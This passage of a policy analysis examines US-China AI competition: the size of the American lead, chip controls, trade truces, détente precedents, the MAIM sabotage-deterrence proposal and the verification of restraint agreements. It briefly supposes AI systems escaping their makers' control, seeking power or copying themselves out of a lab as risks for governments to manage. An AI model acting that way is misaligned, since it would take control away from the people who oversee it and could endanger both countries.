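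**Chinese chips.** China's own factories are the slowest of these threats to the lead. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output of AI compute, already tiny, will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Ding's worry about a separate Chinese supply chain therefore concerns the 2030s more than 2028.

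American companies or the government could do something about most of these by tightening security, blocking suspicious accounts and closing the loophole for remote access. Stopping ideas from spreading would be much harder, since researchers change jobs and competitors learn from a new product that something is possible.

### What could widen the lead

AI that does AI research is the main reason to expect a longer lead, since it should favour whoever has the best models and the most chips to run them on.

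There are signs that AI progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual rules for how loss falls with more compute would have suggested a slowdown. The figures cover only one company, and a lower loss does not translate directly into abilities. They also do not show how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research, or whether Chinese labs have sped up too.

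Faster progress does not by itself give a longer lead in months. Suppose the leader's AI ability initially improves by 14 points a year, and each further point adds 0.28 points a year to a country's pace because better models do better research. A follower that starts 5 points behind then initially improves by 12.6 points a year. The gap in points doubles about every two and a half years, but the follower still reaches every level four and a half months after the leader, because its progress follows the same rule from a later start.

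If AI speeds up research in both countries equally, the Chinese lag stays the same in months, but each month matters more. For the lag to grow in months, China would have to lack something the US has, such as enough chips to run as many AI researchers. The American advantage in compute could therefore matter more than it has so far. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing could push the next model from the Chinese developer Z.ai into 2027 and stretch Moonshot's wait between releases from six months to 12 or longer. Such delays would be better evidence for Anthropic's case than any of the scores up to September.

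### A decisive strategic advantage

The boldest argument for a lead is that it would make China's consent unnecessary. A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority that would let its holder impose its will on every rival. Against a country with nuclear weapons, that requires the ability to prevent retaliation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* describes how a superintelligence might do this, for example through cyberattacks beyond any human hacker's ability.

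An attack meant to disarm China would have to be almost perfect. China has about 600 nuclear warheads. If an attack had a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, six would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be about one in 400. At 99.9%, the chance that none survived would still be only a little better than even. An attack on the command system might disable all the warheads together, so people who take the idea seriously talk about hacking. But the attacker could not test such an attack in advance without revealing it, and could lose several cities if it failed the first time.

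One partial precedent is the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. Washington did not impose its will on the Soviet Union, which tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. American leaders had few bombs in those years and little desire for another war. A superintelligence might be a more usable weapon than an early atomic bomb, but a government would still have to be willing to use it before its rival caught up.

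Whether a lead lasted would also depend on how the rival responded. AI Frontiers argues that if Chinese planners believed the United States was about to build superintelligence, they would have to choose between permanent subordination and action to stop it, such as a cyberattack on American data centres.

Dan Wang, in the letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, would rather have the United States build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI, since China might do better once compute is no longer the main constraint. Nobody can rule out a decisive advantage, but it would take a superintelligence that rivals could not copy in time, a nearly perfect attack and a government ready to gamble on both. A plan for ending the competition should not depend on all three.

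### Kahl's two-power world

Kahl forecasts a divided outcome, which *The Myth of the AI Race* calls "AI bipolarity", because he thinks an advantage in one area does not automatically carry over to another. In January 2026, he already thought the difference between the best American and Chinese models was marginal for drafting text, translation and routine code. He also thought Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip made a divided outcome more likely.

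The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and accounts for about 70% of the world's AI patent filings. Patent counts are a poor guide to quality, and private investment leaves out what the Chinese state spends, but the robot figure covers machines already installed in factories.

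The main challenge to Kahl's forecast comes from Anthropic, which expects frontier AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in models would widen into a lead in everything else. Something like this may well happen in software and design. But factories take years to build, and a better design is worth most to the country that can manufacture it, so China would get a large share of the gains even if the designs came from an American model.

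For the next few years, Kahl's forecast looks more likely than either of Anthropic's scenarios. It describes a steady state rather than an end state. Each country would depend somewhat on an area where the other was stronger.

### The three tests

**Does either side gain by breaking the arrangement?** China would break a lead by catching up, since there is no agreement to violate. It gains from doing so as long as better AI is worth more than it costs, and distillation makes the cost low. A lead passes this test only if Chinese leaders decide that the frontier is not worth the money or that they cannot reach it. Tight controls may delay them without convincing them, because a government that blames its lag on American restrictions has reason to expect more domestic chips to fix it. Kahl's two-power world does a little better, since China would already be strong in what Beijing seems to want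 most.

A durable lead would have to survive shocks. A new training method could reduce the value of the American advantage in compute, as R1 seemed to for a few weeks in early 2025. The theft of a model could erase a 24-month lead in a day. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies use, so a Chinese blockade of the island would stop new deliveries. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the lead would shrink over a few years. A fall in investment could also erode the lead, because private money pays for most of the American effort.

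Public scores put the US lead at about five months in July, with a margin of error almost as large, and they miss whatever the labs keep private. Before Washington could safely ease off, even after two years of seeing weak Chinese models, it would have to be sure that no stronger one was running in a military data centre. Satellites can find large data centres and give some idea of their power supply, but they cannot show which model is running inside, so Beijing would have to let someone in to check.

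## A negotiated settlement

A settlement would give both countries something to lose by walking away, whereas a US lead would last only as long as China stayed behind. The two governments have bargained over trade since 2025. Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. AI entered these talks late, and the leaders have not yet agreed on any AI limit that either side could check.

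### What each side holds

The United States has AI chips, chipmaking tools and hundreds of millions of consumers. China wants access to all three. It also wants Washington to keep its distance from Taiwan, an issue Xi raised again in Shenzhen.

China's strongest leverage is in rare earths, 17 metals used in the powerful magnets in car motors, missiles and hard drives. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In 2025 it restricted exports in response to Trump's tariffs, cutting shipments to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Some car factories had to stop work within weeks. Beijing can also offer to buy more American crops and aircraft, and to let more American companies into its market. A bargain about AI itself would probably require a different concession from China, such as limits on its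 most dangerous models.

Rare earths and chips both lose value as bargaining tools when a government uses them. After China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan paid for a new supply from Australia and became less dependent. American chip controls have likewise pushed China to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can legally buy, because China is trying to build its own. If Beijing doesn't much want the H200, permission to buy it is a small concession.

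Some concessions are easier to take back than others. A president can restore a tariff in days, and China can stop issuing export licences for rare earths almost as fast. But a chip keeps working for years after delivery, so the US government can only block further sales. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw them.

### How neither side goes first alone

Suppose each government can make a concession that leaves it 6 points worse off and the other 10 points better off. If both concede, each gains 4. If only one concedes, it loses 6 and the other gains 10, so neither wants to go first.

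The two governments can split the exchange into ten rounds. In each round, both sides hand over a tenth of the concession, gaining 1 and giving up 0.6. A government that stops conceding saves 0.6 but loses a net gain of 0.4 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off whenever at least two more rounds remain.

If a deal has a fixed last round, either government can cheat in it without losing future profits. Once both expect cheating in that round, they have no reason to comply in the one before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. They can avoid this by agreeing to an exchange with no fixed end, such as annual purchases in return for annual licences.

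An open-ended deal still depends on each side expecting it to last. If the chance of it surviving from one round to the next is *q*, keeping to it is worth 0.4/(1 − *q*) and cheating is worth 1, so keeping to it is better only if *q* is above 0.6. A deal with annual rounds and an even chance of surviving each year falls below that threshold. With monthly rounds, the same deal has a 94% chance of surviving each month, which is well above it.

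Frequent, small exchanges are therefore safer than one grand bargain. They suit soybeans and rare earths better than chips, since China would keep every chip it had already received. Washington could avoid this by letting Chinese companies rent time on chips in American-run data centres, whose operators can cut off a customer the same day.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The trade truce of November 2025 followed this logic. China suspended its broadest rare earth controls for a year. The United States suspended measures against Chinese shipbuilders for the same period, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported that the United States also delayed a rule restricting exports to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. The American and Chinese suspensions ran until 10 November 2026, so both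 governments made their concessions together and could withdraw them at the same time.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the agreements reached in Beijing in May 2026 does not mention AI. According to the fact sheet, China promised to address American complaints about shortages of rare earths, approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, and agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028. Trump and Xi also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

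In Washington in September 2026, the leaders extended the truce by two months, into January 2027, and endorsed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. They also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these AI terms as a single item. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

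After the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Trump told NBC that they also wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Around the same time, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xinhua reported an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for US-China relations.

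The two governments describe the AI terms differently, most of all those from Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November | An "AI Dialogue", to meet next in November |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term | Xinhua calls it AI throughout |
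| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must be involved in major ones | Xinhua says only that AI should always remain under human control |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Agreed in principle, according to Trump | Absent from Xinhua's account |

Both governments have therefore confirmed only the dialogue and the incident channel. Bessent's account of the military understanding varies. In one sentence he applied it to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another only to major operations. The first version would cover most uses of AI in war, such as picking out targets in drone footage, but the second would not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

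The incident channel has a similar gap. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The AI dialogue has met at least once. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in September, shortly before the Washington summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's state broadcaster reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on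 AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the session planned for November took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention one, and five days later a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still listed it as due that month.

The Shenzhen meeting made no progress on the disputes over chips and rare earths, and Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier. The Miami summit has to finish the tariff cuts and probably decide what happens when the truce runs out in January. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had already agreed to keep the truce, but a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne described its future as undecided.

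### Shirk's case for concrete goals

The political scientist Susan Shirk, who handled China policy at the State Department from 1997 to 2000, argues for making such bargains more specific in *Concrete Goals and Strategic Bargaining with China* (Shirk, 2024). She proposes that Washington name the Chinese actions it wants to change, pick those that Beijing might give up, and attach a reward or a penalty to each. The usual American phrase, "strategic competition", gives Beijing no reason to hold back because it sets no limit on how far American sanctions might go and doesn't explain how China could get them lifted.

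Shirk's example on technology is Jake Sullivan's statement that the United States wanted "as large a lead as possible". She thinks he should have tied the restrictions on chips and AI to China's military intimidation of its neighbours, and offered to loosen them if the intimidation eased. She suggests the same kind of trade over Xinjiang, with Washington ending its sanctions on goods from the region if China let the Red Cross confirm that the re-education camps there had closed and that nobody was being forced to work.

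American pressure on China has worked before, at least in part. In the 1990s, American negotiators who could threaten sanctions helped persuade China to stop spreading nuclear and missile technology. In 2022, Biden warned Xi of severe sanctions if China armed Russia for its war in Ukraine, and Shirk credits the warning with preventing lethal aid. But American pressure did not stop China from helping Russia rebuild its arms industry. Shirk acknowledges that China was much weaker in the 1990s.

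Her approach has the advantage that outsiders can count Chinese warplanes near Taiwan far more easily than they can tell what an AI lab is doing. But China could resume the flights the day after a chip delivery and keep the chips, so her offer would be safer if Washington released them in small batches or rented out computing power instead. The offer also assumes that the controls exist to punish bad behaviour. If Washington mainly fears what China's army could do with the chips in a war, a quiet year in the Taiwan Strait would not reassure it much.

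Shirk accepts that bargaining may fail. She wants Washington to make a series of serious offers over a long period and, if they all fail, to conclude that denial is the only option left. Reasonable offers might also appeal to the people who will govern China after Xi.

### Carnegie's picture of the 2030s

*U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, describes where individual trades like Shirk's might lead. In its scenario for the mid-2030s, the United States accepts China's continued growth while balancing Chinese power in Asia. China settles for rough equality in East Asia and a larger global role, and shows that it does not want to replace American dominance with its own. Beijing keeps its claim to Taiwan without stepping up efforts to take the island by force. Arms control and procedures for military crises keep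 the arrangement stable.

The scenario relies on China's growth slowing. The International Monetary Fund expected it to fall from 5% in 2024 to a little over 3% in 2029. At that pace China's economy might overtake America's by 2050, but perhaps by only 15%, which would be too small a lead for China to dominate the world. Neither government would then need to fear being overwhelmed by the other.

Chivvis also expects quarrels over technology to fade. American controls can only delay China, and each new one protects something less important than the last, so in time Washington would run out of restrictions worth adding. The existing ones would stay, and Beijing would come to see them as normal.

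Washington has so far kept adding restrictions. The argument that these controls will matter less over time is also weaker for AI, because each month of delay matters more if progress speeds up. A negotiated settlement is more plausible if AI progress levels off or Chinese factories catch up.

Chivvis and colleagues admit that either country might reject the whole arrangement as too limiting. They also think no trade in chips can remove the difficulty over Taiwan, because the two governments disagree about what the status quo is. Washington defines it by territory, which China threatens to change by force, while Beijing defines it politically and thinks the island is already drifting away with American encouragement.

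### The détente of 1972

Carnegie's precedent is détente, the easing of the Cold War that President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger negotiated with Moscow. Each country had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, the dividing line in Europe had stopped moving, and both wanted to spend less on the arms race. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed three documents at a Moscow summit in May 1972.

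The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A national missile defence would have been extremely expensive, and the other side could have overwhelmed it by building more warheads. Giving up such defences also removed one of each country's reasons to build more warheads. Both agreed not to interfere with the satellites that would check compliance.

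The *Interim Agreement*, the other half of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads a missile could carry. By 1975 the United States had put 550 new three-warhead missiles into existing silos, raising the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding launchers. The Soviet Union did the same with larger missiles later in the decade.

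A limit on AI computing power could fail in the same way. If methods keep becoming six times as efficient each year, then after two years a lab that obeys a fixed cap could do work that would have taken 36 times as much compute at the start.

In the *Basic Principles*, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to avoid military confrontations and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with that aim. The text did not define what would count as unilateral advantage in Africa, Asia or the Middle East. Soviet leaders thought they had won recognition as equals and could go on supporting revolutions abroad, while many Americans thought the Soviets had promised to stop.

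The misunderstanding soon became clear. In October 1973 Moscow threatened to send troops to the war between Israel and its neighbours, and Washington put its nuclear forces on higher alert. In 1975 the Soviet Union backed Cuban troops in Angola. Congress had refused to give the Soviet Union normal trade terms unless it let more people emigrate, mainly Jews. Moscow therefore did not get the trade it had expected, and it cancelled the trade agreement. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to shelve the next arms treaty, SALT II.

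The ABM Treaty, which was precise and checkable, outlived all of this and lasted thirty years, until 2002, whereas the vague agreement was in trouble within 18 months. Satellites also helped American analysts detect a breach of the treaty in 1983, when they spotted a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

Both the "minimum guardrails" and the "strategic stability" formula that Trump and Xi adopted in May 2026 resemble the Basic Principles. The incident channel is also less clear about what to report than a 1971 US-Soviet accord, which required each country to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version could name a few events, such as a model copying itself out of a lab or breaking into another country's power grid.

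### Where a bargain would break

The first problem is that a new leader can abandon a settlement. Barack Obama negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, and Trump abandoned them in 2018 although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. An American treaty binds a successor more tightly, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and a president can still withdraw from it, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty. The understandings of 2026 lack even that protection because they consist of fact sheets, official summaries and remarks to journalists, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

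China can fail to keep its promises even when its leader has not changed. In 2015 Xi agreed that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Such hacking fell for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. In a trade deal of January 2020, China agreed to buy far more American goods and services over two years, but it bought less than 60% of the promised total, partly because of the pandemic.

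A bargain can also break because it trades security for commerce. In September 2025, Washington issued a rule that stopped blacklisted companies from buying restricted goods through their subsidiaries. Ten days later, China announced its broadest rare earth controls. Within weeks, both governments had suspended their new measures. People who believed the American rule protected the country saw Washington trade it away, and each government learned that a new restriction could give it leverage in the next negotiation.

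Commerce is still useful because it gives companies and farmers in both countries a reason to defend the deal. But it works better alongside a security agreement than in exchange for one. Bessent seems to want this separation. He said competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions, and he still argued for an American lead in the same interview.

The last problem is that Washington and Beijing do not own many of the things they would be bargaining over. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Neither government owns Taiwan's chip factories or the South Korean companies that make much of the memory. If Washington loosened its controls on China in return for Chinese purchases of American farm goods, the Dutch and Japanese governments would question whether their own restrictions on chipmaking tools had been worth the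 sales their companies lost. Taiwan has the most to fear. At a meeting in Shenzhen with no Taiwanese official present, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Xinhua.

### The trade truce and the AI terms under the three tests

The trade truce is fairly stable. Each government can hurt the other within weeks, so neither gains much by breaking it, and customs figures show whether rare earths and soybeans are being shipped. Beijing also stayed in the truce when Washington tightened its chip rules just before Shenzhen. But each side will have less to lose from breaking it as the United States and its allies find other sources of rare earths and China makes better chips. The truce doesn't limit what AI either country builds, so it calms the competition without bringing it closer to an end.

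The AI terms do worse. Neither army currently has much to gain from letting AI start a major operation by itself, so the promise about military decisions is very easy to keep. That would change if fighting became so fast that waiting for a human meant losing. The promise would then be valuable but hard to check, because a foreign satellite can detect a missile launch but not who, or what, decided on it. A government that broke the promise could also deny it, since the two governments have not published a common text.

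## Mutual restraint

Neither government has agreed to leave any kind of AI unbuilt. The Shenzhen understanding covers only how militaries use AI, and the "minimum guardrails" remain undefined. The two governments might still hold back, either out of fear of each other's response or under an agreement that each could verify.

Rendall and colleagues explain why two rivals might want mutual restraint. They see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Fear of losing makes a government go faster, but a superintelligence that escaped its makers would threaten both countries, whichever built it. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

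A shared danger alone does not produce restraint. The least cautious government determines the risk for everyone, and a cautious one that stops unilaterally gives its rival the lead. Each therefore needs some assurance that the other will stop too.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a way to get that assurance without trust. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. It works in four steps:

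1. Each government watches the other's AI projects.
2. It makes known which projects it would treat as a bid for dominance.
3. If the rival goes ahead anyway, it sabotages the project. It might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Because each government expects this, neither makes the bid.

The proposal is partly a forecast. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that any great power would act if a rival were building a superintelligence, so sabotage is likely whether or not anyone plans for it. They hope that rules and warnings would make sabotage less chaotic, and that the arrangement would last some years until governments could agree on something easier to verify.

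Frontier AI development is hard to hide because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most labs is weak enough for a capable state to obtain their secrets. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that development will stay this visible, since developers may learn to train models across many sites or in hidden ones. Even a visible data centre does not reveal how dangerous its models are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that the deterrence proposal underrates this difficulty. Spies could provide some of the missing information, but a government that acted on a spy's report could not easily prove to others that it had a good reason.

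**Agreeing on a red line.** A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja respond by drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation of AI with no people in the loop. They also defend some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

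That defence works better for power grids than for AI research. Attacks on grids are rare, and a government can avoid making them. But labs use AI to improve AI every day, and the share of the work that people do will probably shrink gradually. A vague line on AI research would either forbid what both countries already do or forbid nothing until it was too late.

**Sabotage that works.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents, including the Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Those operations achieved little beyond delay. Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment for making heavy water at Vemork in February 1943, but the plant was producing again within months. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more.

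Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter anyone from starting it, as the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in their 2025 reply to MAIM. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose an attempt costs 1 unit, success is worth 20, and sabotage stops nine attempts in ten. An attempt is then worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 on average, so a government would make it. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time before an attempt was no longer worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote the RAND reply, respond that the rival would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down and reveal the rival's intentions.

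A country considering sabotage also has to fear the response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China could therefore decide that sabotage was more dangerous than American superiority. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, if projects became very resistant to hacking, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

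Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace rested on the fact that neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM makes striking first the normal response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A government that attacks first disarms its enemy with probability π and gains *V*. Otherwise it suffers destruction *D*. It pays *I* for the attack either way, so attacking is worthwhile only if

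*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

Let *I* be 10 and *D* be 1,000. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020 for striking to be better than waiting. With a 1% chance, which is closer to what missile submarines allow, it has to be worth more than 100,000, so waiting is nearly always better.

The same model assumes that whoever gets artificial general intelligence first will dominate every field and face no retaliation. Waiting therefore offers no safety, and the follower also suffers if the leader loses control of its AI, so both sides have reason to rush or to attack. Total domination is doubtful because China's 600 warheads would be difficult to disarm, but a government's mistaken belief in it would be enough to start a war.

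Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a panicked government might attack even without a doctrine. But a doctrine still matters because it establishes for officials in advance that attacking is acceptable.

Mazarr would have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would pair the promise with good intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which means dispersing and protecting data centres and preparing society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. That approach conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

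The choice between them depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country control. A country could then absorb each new threat as it came. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion could leave rivals far behind within months, countries would have little time to adapt, and resilience might not be enough.

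### Reassuring a rival that might strike first

The leading country can also make itself less threatening to its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They see this as in the US interest, because a rival that feared for its survival might attack first.

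Partial reassurance could be enough to prevent a Chinese attack. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 21%. If that outcome would do China 100 units of harm and launching a preventive attack would do it 15, the expected harm from waiting is 21 and China attacks. If American promises and safeguards lower Beijing's estimate that Washington would use the advantage from 50% to 30%, the expected harm from waiting falls to 12.6 and China waits.

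Beijing would have two reasons to doubt any American promise. Incentives that restrain the United States today might have little effect once it was far more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. The second reason, which they call the *type shift* problem, is that American intentions could change, whether through an election or because power changes the people who hold it.

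Making a sacrifice to look trustworthy does not solve either problem. An aggressive government would willingly make the same sacrifice, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready to dominate. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word works better, but it has to be larger than the gain from domination. Ordinary embarrassment would be far too small a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country that had outgrown the rest of the world could ignore foreign opinion.

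Washington could adopt some of the paper's remedies now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, require Congress to approve a first strike, or tighten oversight of secret weapons programmes. Rush Doshi found that the Communist Party's fears persisted through years of friendly American policy, which suggests that Beijing would discount these modest signals.

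The more speculative remedies would make domination costly or technically impossible:

- The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an attack, or missiles that switch themselves off over another country's territory.
- Its military data centres could lose power automatically if sensors detected an American first strike.

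The last idea resembles the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025. But an automatic penalty needs sensors that nobody can fool, and an aggressive superpower might take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

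Even a sincere government would struggle to prove that it had restrained itself. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help with domination and that there are no others.

### How fast an agreement has to catch a cheat

The problem with the border forts also arises when two governments agree to hold back. Either one benefits from cheating if it can hide it for long enough, and how long is enough depends on what each side gains from the agreement.

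Suppose each government receives a monthly payoff. While both keep the agreement, each gets *R*. A government that cheats unnoticed gets *T*, which is larger than *R*. After *n* months the other side discovers the cheating and drops the agreement too. From then on both race openly and each gets *P*, which is lower than *R*. Each government values a payoff next month at *d* times the same payoff now.

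Keeping the agreement is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth *T* for *n* months and *P* afterwards, or (*T*(1 − *d*^*n*) + *P* *d*^*n*)/(1 − *d*). Comparing the two gives the *detection condition*. Restraint holds if

*d*^*n* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With *d* = 0.95, the condition holds as long as the other side discovers the cheating within 13 months. If cheating is worth more, so that *T* is 9, the right-hand side rises to 0.75 and the limit falls to five months.

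A *d* of 0.95 describes a government that values a gain a year away at about half of the same gain today, either because it is impatient or because it expects the deal to collapse for other reasons. At *d* = 0.99, the two limits become 68 months and 28 months. Anything that makes a deal look durable therefore makes it easier to police.

The formula assumes that a cheat stops gaining once it is caught. If cheating brings a decisive advantage, the other side can no longer respond effectively, so the cheat's payoff never falls to *P*. The cheat gets at least *T* for ever, which is better than *R* however patient it is. No threat of future racing can then sustain the agreement.

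In that case, stability depends on *breakout time*, the time a side that abandons restraint needs to reach the capability the restraint was meant to prevent. The other side has to notice the cheating and respond effectively within that time. If breakout takes 12 months and a response takes four, the other side has to notice within eight months.

If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of spotting a secret project, the project has a 43% chance of staying hidden for eight months. That falls to 6% if the monthly chance of detection is 30%. A government might still gamble on 6% if it believed that success would bring world domination and that getting caught would only mean a return to racing.

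Negotiators can lengthen breakout time as well as improve detection. The 2015 deal with Iran did both. Before the deal, American officials thought Iran needed two or three months to make enough uranium for a bomb. Iran then removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, which lengthened its breakout time to about a year. A pause in AI that left every chip running in its owner's data centre would have a short breakout time, since either government could start training the next day.

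### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit how much compute developers use for training, what their models can do, or how people use them. Outsiders can verify limits on training compute far more easily than the other two.

| Limit | What inspectors could check | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip sales, power use, data centres and training records | Better methods, or many small hidden sites |
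| Capabilities | Tests of models that each side declares | Hidden models, or retraining after the test |
| Uses | Published rules and usage logs, if the other side shares them | Keeping a separate system, or altering the logs |

Training compute leaves physical traces. The 30,000 H100 chips used for a training run of 10^26 operations would draw about 42 megawatts with cooling, as much as 35,000 American homes, and a satellite could spot the building. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could also count the chips where they are made. But a run of 10^24 operations needs only 300 chips for a little over three months, and they draw little more power than a large supermarket. A limit that low on training compute would therefore require inspectors to track individual chips.

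Hendrycks and Khoja suggest chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. More ambitious designs would build the limits into the chips, which could then block a forbidden training run. Patell and Guest report an estimate that such chips could take several years to develop. They also note that a developer might want to hide its methods from inspectors. A monitoring system that reported only how much computing a site had done would protect those methods better than one that examined the model.

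In the long run, as Rendall and colleagues warn, better algorithms could let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

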